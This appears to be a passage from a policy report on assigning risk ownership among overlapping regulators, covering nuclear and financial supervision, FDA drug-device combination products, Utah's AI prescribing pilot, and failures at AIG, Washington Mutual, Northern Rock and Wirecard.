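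The Treasury and both regulators consulted on reforms in July 2025 and published their decisions on 22 April 2026. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) explains that they want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individuals accountable. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) sets out the first phase, which covers matters such as criminal record checks and temporary cover for absent managers. This phase also changes the rules on prescribed responsibilities, statements and maps. Most of these changes took effect on 24 April, and the reporting changes on 10 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026).

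Deeper cuts need an Act of Parliament. The government has also proposed shorter deadlines for the regulators to decide on senior managers' applications (HM Treasury, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026). Faster approvals could reduce the time that a stand-in holds a responsibility. Less frequent or less detailed paperwork would be a worse change if it left the map of responsibilities out of date, because the map could then name an owner who has left.

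### Nuclear operators and their regulators

International nuclear rules make the operator the owner of a plant's safety risk. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, prime responsibility for safety rests with the company that holds the licence. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Fundamental Safety Principles add that the company cannot delegate this responsibility. The regulator is a second checker that can refuse a licence or shut the plant, but its approval does not relieve the operator of blame.

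Fingleton found that these roles had blurred in Britain. An operator has to write a *safety case*, a document arguing that its plant is safe. Operators had come to write theirs to satisfy the regulator, often with consultants' help, and the documents grew so long and technical that they were hard to use. Fingleton thought this diluted the operators' accountability. In the defence sector, internal reviewers who were supposed to confirm that others had done the technical work properly were redoing it, which gives the owner a reason to do less.

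The international rules don't determine which regulator leads when there are several. A single British defence project can have six regulators, with none in charge. Fingleton proposed a five-member Commission for Nuclear Regulation that could settle disputes between regulators and make the final decision on major questions. Until Parliament created it, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the main safety regulator, would lead by default.

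Fingleton also wanted each type of hazard to have only one regulator, as far as possible, and wanted the ONR to merge with the defence nuclear safety regulator. For radioactive substances, though, the taskforce proposed giving the ONR the same powers as the Environment Agency and letting the two agree on which would lead at each site. Their powers would overlap more, but each site would have one lead regulator, which is close to exclusive ownership. Some people had told the taskforce that moving the work entirely to the ONR would leave the agency's pollution and habitat staff less familiar with nuclear sites.

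The taskforce also wanted each regulator to appoint an internal challenger for important projects, but only to question decisions that were too cautious. Anyone worried about missed risks would want a challenger who questions decisions that are too lenient.

The UK government accepted the recommendations but changed some details. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) made the ONR the single point of contact for developers from March 2026 and promised a working Commission by summer 2028 and a completed merger by the end of that year. For radioactive substances, the government chose closer cooperation between the ONR and the Environment Agency, with further changes if that falls short. It also acknowledged that no single body can arbitrate between the regulators, so until the Commission exists, the ONR coordinates oversight but does not own the risk.

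An earlier effort at Britain's Sellafield nuclear site suggests what a coordinator can achieve. Since 2014, six organisations involved with the site have met every quarter to remove obstacles to cleaning it up, with some success. Fingleton notes that this approach worked only where the organisations agreed on an urgent priority.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) held the first meeting of the new group early in 2026, according to its *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). By September the six regulators had agreed terms of reference and chosen priority projects, the ONR explained in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The Environment Agency told ministers that month that finding enough nuclear expertise would be critical, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to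 implement reforms* (2026).

Progress on the whole package has been slower. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May, but it had no timetable at that point, according to Bevan Brittan's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, see a tension between ministers' strategic direction and the regulators' independence, which may end up in court.

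The reforms are mainly meant to make building reactors faster and cheaper without lowering safety standards. Faster approvals would not show whether a single lead misses fewer risks than six regulators do.

### What to put in writing

A written assignment should have six entries. The table shows them for the missing-scan risk, assuming the authorities have chosen the device assessor as owner.

| Entry | Example |
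|---|---|
| Boundary | The software reports findings from a scan it never received, in any field it fills in, at any hospital that uses it |
| Owner | The device assessor, with a named official |
| Second checker | The model's supervisor, which withholds scans from its own sample of cases each year and reports to the health ministry |
| Default owner | The health ministry, for any related failure outside the boundary |
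| Handover trigger | The firm moves to another assessor |
| Review date | 1 December 2027, or earlier if the developer retrains the model |

The boundary should describe a harm in words that a hospital engineer and a lawyer would read the same way. If it said "model failures", the two overseers could argue again about whether a broken link to the image archive counts as one. It also helps to test the wording on a few awkward cases, such as a scan that arrives but belongs to another patient. This boundary doesn't cover that case, so the ministry is responsible for it until somebody else accepts it.

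The owner, the second checker and the default owner must all sign the assignment, because a body can't answer for a duty it doesn't know it has. When a handover trigger occurs, the old owner keeps the risk until the new one confirms in writing that it has the powers and records it needs. If the review date passes without a review, the owner should remain answerable for the risk, and the default owner has to find out why nobody held the review.

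## Choosing the owner when a product falls under two sets of rules

The written assignment for the X-ray software covers one risk on one product. A regulator that receives new products all year needs a general rule for choosing the owner. The FDA has such a rule for products that are part drug and part device, and it defined the rule's central test in a 2005 regulation.

### Products that are both drug and device

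According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage (2021), American law defines a drug broadly, as an article intended to diagnose or treat disease. It defines a device as an instrument or similar article that does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action or by being metabolised.

The rules differ largely because drugs and devices go wrong in different ways. A drug can be too strong, react with another drug or damage the liver after months of use, so its maker normally has to run clinical trials. A device can snap, leak or confuse its user. Its maker can often sell it after showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

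A *combination product* joins a drug, a device or a *biologic* (such as a vaccine) with at least one of the others. A drug-coated stent, for example, is a mesh tube that props open a narrowed artery while its coating releases a drug that stops tissue from growing back and blocking the artery. A prefilled injector holds a dose of medicine and a spring that pushes it through a needle, so patients can inject themselves at home. RAPS quotes the European Medicines Agency's estimate that about one in four medicines authorised centrally for the whole EU includes a device.

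### How the FDA picks a lead centre

The FDA has separate centres for drugs, devices and biologics. In December 2002 it set up an Office of Combination Products, whose duties include assigning products promptly, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. The office gives each product one *lead centre*, as follows:

1. The company files a *request for designation*. It describes the product and recommends a lead centre, as the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, sets out.
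2. The office identifies the product's *modes of action*, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines as the means by which it achieves its intended therapeutic effect. Each is the action of a drug, a device or a biologic.
3. The office decides which of these is the *primary mode of action*. This is the one "expected to make the greatest contribution to the overall intended therapeutic effects", in the wording that Lexaris reproduces. The centre responsible for that type of product leads.
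4. If the office cannot tell with reasonable certainty, it looks for precedent, as RAPS's *Jurisdiction and Regulatory Pathway* explains. The lead goes to the centre that already handles combination products raising similar questions. Without a precedent, it goes to the centre with the most expertise in the product's most significant safety and effectiveness questions.
5. The office has 60 days from the filing date to send a letter naming the lead centre and any centres to consult. If it misses the deadline, the company's recommendation becomes the assignment, according to FindLaw.

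The stent is an easy case. The metal tube holds the artery open and the drug helps keep it open, so the device centre leads and can consult the drug centre. The injector is easy too. The medicine treats the disease and the device only delivers the medicine, so the drug centre leads.

A standard hard case is a contact lens that corrects the wearer's sight and also releases a drug for glaucoma. Neither action serves the other, so the office cannot say which is primary. If no similar product exists, the drug centre would probably lead, because the slow release of a glaucoma drug into the eye raises harder questions than an ordinary contact lens, which reviewers know well.

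The main test and the last fallback rule can assign a product to different centres, because the main test depends on where the benefit comes from and the fallback depends on where the hardest safety questions lie. If a stent carried a drug that nobody had used before, the drug would be the greatest uncertainty, but the device centre would still lead. Its reviewers would need good advice from the drug centre.

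The 60-day deadline means that every request results in a lead centre, even if the office does nothing. But a company may get the centre it wanted without anyone having considered its reasons. This is tolerable here because all the candidate centres belong to the FDA and can ask one another for help.

### Delays, appeals and the Genus case

Companies have complained more about consultation between centres than about the choice of lead centre. In a 2014 industry survey, several reported that the FDA's centres coordinated badly, causing confusion and delays. The FDA responded with an internal study in 2015. Applications for combination products had stayed fairly steady since 2007, but consultations had risen sharply since the agency began counting them in 2003. Citeline's *FDA Says Its Taking Steps To Simplify Combo Product Consultations* reports that a significant portion began with drug reviewers'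 questions to the device centre.

More consultations per application could mean that reviewers had become more willing to seek expert help or that they were passing routine questions back and forth, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

An independent review in 2020, which the FDA commissioned from the consultancy Eastern Research Group, was more favourable. It studied the experiences of FDA staff and companies. *Combination products* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the agency got generally positive marks, with room to improve communication. FDAnews' *Bureaucracy Within FDA Delays Some Combination Product Reviews* adds that poor communication between the drug and device centres still sometimes caused delays. Both reviews mainly examined how smoothly the process ran, so neither shows whether a lead centre with a consultant misses fewer faults than two centres with equal responsibility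 would.

Appeals can also be slow. One company had waited 18 months for a decision on its appeal when its representatives petitioned the FDA to set time limits, according to Medtech Insight's *Combination Product Designations At US FDA Need Faster Appeals, Petition Says*.

The FDA also has less freedom to classify products than it once claimed. Genus Medical Technologies made Vanilla SilQ, a barium contrast agent that patients drink to make the gut easier to see on an X-ray. The FDA accepted that the drink appeared to meet the definition of a device, but in 2017 the agency designated it a drug because it regulated all such agents as drugs. Genus estimated that getting the product to market would cost about $60,000 as a device and $500,000 as a drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genus Scores Win in FDA Battle Over Classification of Product* (2021).

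Genus sued, and the FDA argued that it could choose which rules to apply when a product met the definitions of both a drug and a device, according to Justia's *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). Because the definition of a drug is so broad that it covers nearly every device, this argument would have let the agency apply the more expensive drug rules to almost any device. In April 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FDA had acted unlawfully by classifying the drink as a drug without first considering how it works.

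In August 2021 the FDA announced that it would start moving some products from the drug rules to the device rules (Craven, 2021, *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices*). In December 2022 Congress classified contrast agents as drugs, which restored the FDA's policy for them but not its general freedom to choose between the two sets of rules.

Vanilla SilQ was not a combination product, but the ruling still affects how the FDA assigns such products, because the office has to establish which parts are drugs and which are devices before it can ask which part matters most. The case also shows the risk of relying on precedent. A fallback rule based on precedent favors consistency, but the court found the FDA's consistent treatment of contrast agents unlawful.

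### Europe's compulsory second opinion

European law also goes by the product's main action, but it divides the work between separate organisations. *Notified bodies*, mostly private companies designated by governments, assess devices. National authorities or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assess medicines, and the European Commission formally approves those that go through the EMA.

*NB Perspective on Combinations* (2020) describes a drug-coated stent as a device whose drug has only a supporting role. A notified body therefore decides, but it must first seek a scientific opinion from a medicines authority, as EMA's *Questions & Answers for applicants, marketing authorisation holders of medicinal products* explains.

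The injector instead goes to the medicines authority under Article 117 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The article applies when the drug has the main action and the drug and device form a single, non-reusable unit and are meant only for use together. The company must include evidence about the device in its application for the medicine. EMA guidance from December 2025 lists what it can submit: the device maker's declaration of conformity, a certificate, or a notified body's opinion. The medicines authority then decides on the whole product.

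The older directives required the device part to meet essential safety requirements but did not make clear that a notified body had to be involved, according to Citeline's *Why The New EU Medtech Regulations Have Caused Chaos And Concern*. Article 117 in effect added a second checker for many injectors, but the medicines authority remained the owner.

The arrangement has some weaknesses. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, as the Gujarat factories chose and paid their auditors under the old rules. Only 17 of the 39 notified bodies had experience issuing Article 117 opinions by April 2024, according to Making Pharma Industry's *Integral Drug-Device Combinations (IDDCs) and MDR Article 117*. Danish industry groups argue in Medicoindustrien's *Remove ambiguity and strengthen coordination for integral drug-device combination products (iDDCs)* that the EU should amend the article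 and strengthen the EMA's role as coordinator.

The main practical difference from the American system is who decides what the second checker is asked. An FDA lead centre asks its consultant about whatever concerns it, whereas a notified body has the set question of whether the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. Team-NB's *Notified Body Opinion* (2021), a template from the European association of notified bodies, is built around those requirements. A set question makes it harder to overlook the device altogether, but the answer may contain little information about how this device behaves with this drug.

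### A dose that stays in the injector

Suppose a company fills an injector with a thick liquid drug that takes 15 seconds to pass through the needle when cold. Patients with arthritis find the injector painful to hold and lift it after eight seconds, so they lose part of the dose. The fault appears only when these patients use this drug in this injector. The drug passes laboratory tests for strength, and a technician who holds the injector against a pad for 15 seconds gets the full dose.

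In the United States, the drug centre, as the lead, would be responsible for this risk. But if it asked the device centre only whether the spring worked, it would get an accurate and reassuring reply. In Europe, the notified body might check that the instructions were clear and leave the effect of a partial dose to the medicines authority. The medicines authority might see a favourable opinion on the device and assume that it covered how patients hold the injector. Reviewers in both systems can ask for a study with real patients, so the problem would be assumed coverage rather than a legal gap.

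The stent has a similar weak point. A small change in how the factory applies the coating could alter how fast the drug comes off the metal. A device reviewer might treat this as a manufacturing detail, even though a drug reviewer would consider it a change of dose.

Such risks can also return after approval. If the company made the injector's drug more concentrated, the liquid would be thicker and patients would have to hold the injector for longer. According to Citeline's *EMA Answers More Questions For Manufacturers of Drug-Device Combos*, a change to the medicine may require a new or updated opinion on the device, but somebody first has to notice that the new liquid affects the device. The lead could help by naming the harm in its request, such as "a patient lifts the injector early and receives a partial dose", and asking the other body whether it had tested for that.

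### AI that prescribes in Utah

Software that prescribes medicine is harder to assign because its two possible regulators are not part of the same agency. US states license doctors and regulate how they practice, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software.

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI chatbot from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for such trials, but only jointly with the agency that regulates the field, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's licensing division. The office and the division relaxed rules on licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

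The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of safeguards. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the results are good, doctors instead review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and later check a random sample. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

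Utah did not waive federal law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs and showing it to the office on request. The office could therefore run the whole pilot without asking whether the FDA had reviewed the software.

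The state's medical licensing board was not involved at the start. Its chair, Alan Smith, said members learned of the pilot from the news, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Smith pointed out that the list of about 190 medicines included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In April, 11 of the 14 board members called for the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, noting that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. It said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data.

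A useful row for a coverage table is Smith's example in which "the AI renews a blood thinner for a patient who has since developed an ulcer".

| | Utah's AI office and licensing division | Medical licensing board | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Can change or cancel the pilot | Can only advise | Can regulate the software if it is a device, which is in dispute |
| Test performed | Reviews company reports on how often doctors agree with the AI | None known; invited to see the data | None announced |
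| Whom it looks to for the rest | The company, for any federal permission | The state, which it asked to suspend the pilot | Not stated publicly |

Only the doctors who review the renewals can catch this error directly. But a doctor who sees the AI's decision first may accept it too readily, like the nurses who heard a colleague's dose before checking it. The doctors' rate of agreement with the AI could then make it look better than it is. The state could test this by having some doctors decide on renewals without seeing the AI's answer.

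According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state has so far reported only incidents of "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings come from comparisons that Doctronic submitted.

In October Utah added three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). These thresholds are low for detecting rare harms. If one patient in 200 had a serious reaction that the AI should have foreseen, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 would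 have it.

#### What the FDA has said

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reports that the FDA had not commented publicly on the Utah pilot by April. Bressman, a professor of medicine, argues that the software meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. Doctronic and Utah regard prescribing as medical practice, which is for states to regulate. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told IT Brief UK that either the FDA or the state could have a claim. In July an FDA spokesperson said only that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

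In December 2025, the FDA cleared a more limited product, UpDoc, which talks adults with type 2 diabetes through changes to their insulin under a plan set by their clinician. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model handles only the conversation, according to the law firm Steptoe. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper ranks software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. One example is software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), which suggests the agency thinks autonomous prescribing could fall within its rules. But the paper does not settle which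 functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to use the approaches it describes.

The paper is clearer about software built on another company's model. The device maker has to evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. For the hospital's X-ray software, that would make the seller responsible for finding out what the software does when it is given no scan. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asked how device makers should detect changes to the underlying model, and how manufacturers,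 hospitals and others should divide monitoring after sale.

#### Does the software have a primary mode of action?

Taken literally, the FDA's test cannot settle the dispute in Utah. The test is for choosing between drugs, devices and biologics, and Doctronic's software is not part of the pills it renews. The Utah dispute is over whether the software is a product or is practising medicine, much as the dispute over laboratory-developed tests was over whether they were devices or professional services. There is also no office with authority over both the FDA and Utah that could send a letter of designation.

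The idea behind the test still helps somewhat. UpDoc mainly carries out a clinician's plan, so its most important contribution is like a calculator's, and the device regulator is a sensible lead. Doctronic's most important contribution is judging that the patient should keep taking the medicine, which is closer to a doctor's work and favours the state as lead.

But a test based on benefit can fail to identify the source of the danger. Doctronic's software might misread a pharmacy record, or behave differently after a model update, and a medical board may know little about either. The last fallback rule would assign the product to the regulator with the most expertise in the most significant safety questions. Here that expertise is divided, since doctors know when a blood thinner has become unsafe, while the FDA has more experience testing medical software. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's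 July report, the five-member board overseeing the pilot consists of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

The FDA's procedure would be easier to borrow than its test. So far, the company's own view of which rules apply has prevailed because the FDA has not challenged it. That resembles the 60-day default, except that there was no formal request, no deadline and no letter naming whom the state should consult. A joint procedure could require a prescribing company to notify both regulators, and require the regulators to name a lead and a second checker before the first patient uses the software. If the regulators failed to agree in time, the pilot should wait, because the state and the FDA cannot count on each other's help as two centres of one agency can.

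Bressman mentions a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe with a state's approval. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill of this kind, would also require the FDA to authorise the software. It would establish a role for both the state and the FDA without making either the owner.

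## Dividing a bank or insurer among several supervisors

The FDA assigns each product to one of its own centres. A financial group is harder to assign to a single supervisor. It may own a savings bank, a dozen insurers and a trading business abroad, and a loss in one can bring down the rest.

### Where to draw the lines

Governments can divide supervision by type of firm, with one agency for banks, another for insurers and a third for brokers. They can also divide it by legal entity, so that each company in a group answers to whichever agency licensed it. A group with insurers in five American states then has at least five insurance supervisors.

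Britain divides supervision by purpose, with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) responsible for a large bank's soundness and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for its conduct. A government can also appoint a lead supervisor for a whole group to examine how its companies affect one another, while other agencies supervise each one.

Most countries mix these methods. The insurer AIG had state supervisors for its insurance companies and a federal lead supervisor for the group, but it still needed the largest rescue of the 2008 financial crisis.

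### AIG

AIG had about $1 trillion in assets and did business in 130 countries. In 1999 it obtained a charter for a small savings bank, which under American law made the federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) the supervisor of the entire group. The savings bank held 0.14% of AIG's assets at the end of 2008, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the government's bailouts.

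Two businesses caused AIG to run out of cash. The first, a London-based unit called AIG Financial Products, sold *credit default swaps*, contracts that pay the buyer if a borrower defaults. By December 2005 it had about $80 billion of swaps and commitments on bundles of debt, many of which contained risky mortgages. The contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as security if the bundles lost market value or AIG's own credit rating fell. AIG could therefore run short of cash before any of the insured debts defaulted.

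The second business was *securities lending*. AIG's life insurers lent out bonds in return for cash, which the borrowers could reclaim at short notice. Lenders normally invest such cash in assets that are easy to sell. From late 2005, AIG put much of it into mortgage securities, which made up 60% of its American pool when the pool peaked at $76 billion in 2007. In September 2008 the swap buyers and the bond borrowers both wanted their cash, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) lent AIG $85 billion.

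#### Who examined the swaps

Only the OTS had authority over Financial Products. It reviewed the unit several times from 2004 and told AIG's board in March 2006 about weaknesses in stress testing and credit risk management. But it paid little attention to the swaps. *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes a limited review in July 2007, a week before Goldman Sachs first demanded cash from the unit. The examiners concluded that the risk was too small to measure and postponed a fuller review, citing a lack of time and staff. The fuller review began ten days before AIG asked the Fed for a rescue and ended more than a month after the company failed.

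OTS officials later disagreed about whether this had been their job. Finn (2010), a regional director, testified in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* that the agency's authority over parent companies existed mainly to protect their savings banks. John Reich, a former OTS director, told the Commission he had never been sure what authority the agency had over Financial Products. He said that for the OTS to take total responsibility for AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant".

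The acting director, Scott Polakoff, was more forthright at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in March 2009 (*American International Group*, 2009). A Fed official had just told senators that nobody was responsible for the whole company. Polakoff replied that the OTS was, including for Financial Products. He said the agency should have taken "an entirely different approach" to the swaps in 2004, and that a lack of legal powers or resources was not why it had failed to see how large the problem was.

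Polakoff's account of the agency's authority fits the evidence best, because the OTS did examine the unit. The legal gap was therefore only partial. Congress had deregulated swaps, so no rule required AIG to hold capital against them as an insurer would have had to. Finn wanted any future group supervisor to have the power to impose capital requirements, which suggests that the OTS's own powers were limited. But the main cause was the OTS's weak capacity. The Commission concluded that the OTS could not supervise a company of AIG's size and complexity and did not recognise the danger in the swaps.

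#### Who examined the securities lending

State insurance departments were mainly responsible for overseeing the securities lending. Insurers from several states took part in a pool that an AIG affiliate managed, so each department saw only a share of it. New York's insurers accounted for about 8%. State regulators told the Panel that they discovered the mortgage securities in mid-2007, more than a year after AIG started buying them. New York's insurance superintendent, Eric Dinallo, admitted to the senators that before 2007 the regulators had not monitored or coordinated the programme as well as they could have.

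The OTS could have looked as well, but a 1999 law steered it towards relying on the state departments, partly to reduce duplicate work. It could demand information directly from an insurer only for certain reasons, such as a material risk to the savings bank or its parent. OTS staff told the Panel that, as far as they knew, the agency had never made that case at AIG.

As a result, both the OTS and the state departments missed a contradiction inside the company. Financial Products stopped selling swaps on risky mortgages in December 2005 because it thought lending standards were slipping. At about the same time, the securities lending business started buying mortgage securities. A group supervisor is supposed to compare the decisions of a company's different businesses. When a senator asked about it, Dinallo said he had not known of the decision at Financial Products, and Polakoff said the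 OTS should go back and ask its staff what they had told the states.

Assumed coverage is a likelier explanation for this than lack of contact. The OTS had information-sharing agreements with all but two state insurance regulators, and from 2006 it held annual meetings of AIG's supervisors. But it relied on the states to supervise the insurers, and no state was responsible for AIG's total exposure to mortgages. The testimony does not establish what the states thought the OTS was doing.

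It's also uncertain how much the securities lending mattered. Dinallo argued that its losses of about $17 billion were less than 5% of the life insurers' assets, and that the bond borrowers panicked only because of the swaps. The Panel replied that the regulators' confidence depended partly on the parent company having money to spare, and that Financial Products needed that money too.

#### Europe stands back

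European Union law required foreign financial groups to have an adequate group supervisor at home. The OTS lobbied to be recognized as one, partly for the prestige, according to ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up to the Job*. In January 2007 the French banking regulator accepted OTS supervision as equivalent to Europe's own, which exempted Financial Products from most British and European oversight. The decision gave the OTS no new powers, and Reich later admitted he had not understood the responsibilities that came with it.

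The European authorities assumed, with official approval, that the OTS had made a thorough check, but it had not. The decision came 13 months after Financial Products stopped selling the riskiest swaps, so it can't explain how AIG accumulated them. At most, it removed a chance during 2007 for another supervisor to make AIG prepare for the losses.

Congress later abolished the OTS. In July 2012, the bailout's inspector general complained that AIG's non-insurance business had had no consolidated banking regulator for more than two years (*AIG Remains in TARP* (2012)). By the following year the Federal Reserve was overseeing AIG, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Five years later, AIG bailout still resonates* (2013). AIG's survival since then is little evidence that the new arrangement works, because the company had already shed most of the dangerous business.

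### Washington Mutual

The OTS was also the main supervisor of Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion in assets. It failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and JPMorgan Chase bought it for $1.9 billion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured Washington Mutual's deposits and had backup authority to examine the bank.

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate subcommittee report, describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly identified serious problems with Washington Mutual's lending, property appraisals and risk management from 2004 to 2008. Managers promised to correct them and didn't, but the OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. The bank's examination fees funded a significant part of the OTS budget, according to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin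 Blames OTS Execs*.

The FDIC pressed the OTS to be tougher. In February 2007 it asked to review Washington Mutual's loan files to find out whether the bank was following new guidance on risky mortgages, but the OTS refused. An agreement between the agencies set out when the FDIC could use its backup authority. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) concluded that the agreement kept the FDIC from getting the information it needed to judge the risk to its insurance fund.

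Such an agreement can easily become circular. If the second agency must show that a bank is in danger before it may open the loan files, it may need those files to prove the danger.

The inspectors general criticised the FDIC as well as the OTS, and the FDIC had stronger powers that it did not use in 2008 because of the procedural steps involved (Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*).

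Lax enforcement and the agencies' rivalry over access caused the outcome. Both agencies knew that the bank's lending was risky, so the problem was not that each assumed the other had the risk covered. A legal gap or poor detection doesn't explain the outcome either, because the OTS had found the faults and had the legal power to act. Making one agency responsible for the risk would not have helped, because the OTS already was. The bank needed a second supervisor that could get the files without the OTS's consent.

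The inspectors general urged the FDIC to revisit the agreement, and abolishing the OTS removed the agency that had blocked the FDIC. Neither step guarantees that a future main supervisor will welcome another agency's assessment.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that depended on borrowing from other financial firms. When those firms became reluctant to lend in August 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for help. News of this in September set off the first run on a British bank since Victorian times, as the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* recounts.

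The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised Northern Rock, the Bank of England could lend to it in an emergency, and the Treasury was responsible for public money. The three worked under a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006) stating that each must have "unambiguous and well-defined responsibilities". These were clear enough in ordinary times, but the memorandum left it unclear who would take charge if a failing bank needed all three at once.

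Several things went wrong at Northern Rock before any authority had to lead the response. The FSA acknowledged "clearly supervisory failings" (*FSA replies to Treasury's allegations of failure*), so weak supervision was one cause. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, blamed the law. He said that four apparently unconnected pieces of legislation had together stopped the Bank from lending secretly, and that takeover rules had prevented a quick sale. John McFall, the Treasury Committee's chairman, thought there was something "fundamentally wrong" with the three-authority structure (*King questioned over Northern Rock debacle*).

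King had an interest in blaming the law, but independent evidence supports his complaint. In 2004 the three authorities rehearsed a bank failure and found gaps in the legislation, according to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). The chairman of the Public Accounts Committee said "nothing much was done" about the Treasury's lack of preparation (The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*).

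The rehearsal shows that all three authorities knew about the legal gap, so it did not stay open because each assumed another had covered it. Their inaction looks more like Buzbee's regulatory commons, in which everyone can see a problem but no one in particular has to fix it. Even after the run, the Treasury regarded Northern Rock's directors as in charge of finding a buyer, although growing sums of public money were at stake.

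Britain replaced the FSA with the PRA and the FCA in 2013. A later memorandum, published by the Bank of England, says the key principle of crisis management is to make clear "who is in charge of what, and when", and it puts the Bank in charge of operations. The current *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also covers the Treasury's power to direct the Bank. The arrangement has had one modest test, in March 2023, when the authorities sold the British arm of the failed Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC over a weekend for £1. That was much quicker than the rescue of Northern Rock, but the British arm was small and had a willing buyer.

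### Wirecard

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that billions of euros were missing from its accounts. On 22 June a spokesman for BaFin, the federal financial regulator, said "Wirecard is not supervised by Bafin", according to Central Banking's *Bafin says it did not supervise scandal-hit Wirecard*. BaFin did supervise the group's bank. The dispute was over who should have checked the parent company's anti-money-laundering controls.

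In 2017, after a joint examination with Germany's central bank, BaFin classified the parent as a technology company instead of a financial holding company. According to a question tabled in the Bundestag, BaFin believed this made the state of Bavaria responsible for supervising the global payments group for money laundering, through a local authority, the district government of Lower Bavaria.

The district government first contacted BaFin about this on 25 February 2020, according to the Bundesregierung's *Zur Einstufung der Wirecard AG als Technologieunternehmen und zur Verbindung zum Zahlungsdiensteaufsichtsgesetz* (2020), the federal government's reply to a parliamentary question. The district said it considered itself responsible and asked BaFin to confirm this. In an internal BaFin email, *Wirecard AG/Zuständigkeit Bezirksregierung Niederbayern*, Pötzsch (2020) explains that BaFin did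 not think it could rule on a state's responsibilities, and told the district so on 27 May. The district reaffirmed its responsibility that day but later withdrew. In July, Bavaria's interior minister said the district was not responsible, and a member of the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, asked how that fitted with the district's earlier letters.

From 2017 to February 2020 this looks like assumed coverage, at least on BaFin's side, because BaFin thought the work belonged to Bavaria. Nearly three years passed before the two bodies discussed it. The district's view during that time is less clear. Once the letters began, both knew the question was unsettled, so they were disputing responsibility. If Bavaria's final position and BaFin's classification were both right, there was also a legal gap.

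That classification is doubtful. The law firm CBH describes BaFin's and Bavaria's opposing positions. In a separate note, it points out that the European Central Bank barred its staff from owning Wirecard shares because the bank regarded Wirecard as a financial company. BaFin's staff could trade them. But a rule on staff share dealing may define a financial company differently from supervisory law, and the question in the Bundestag quotes a statement that the central bank had agreed with the classification.

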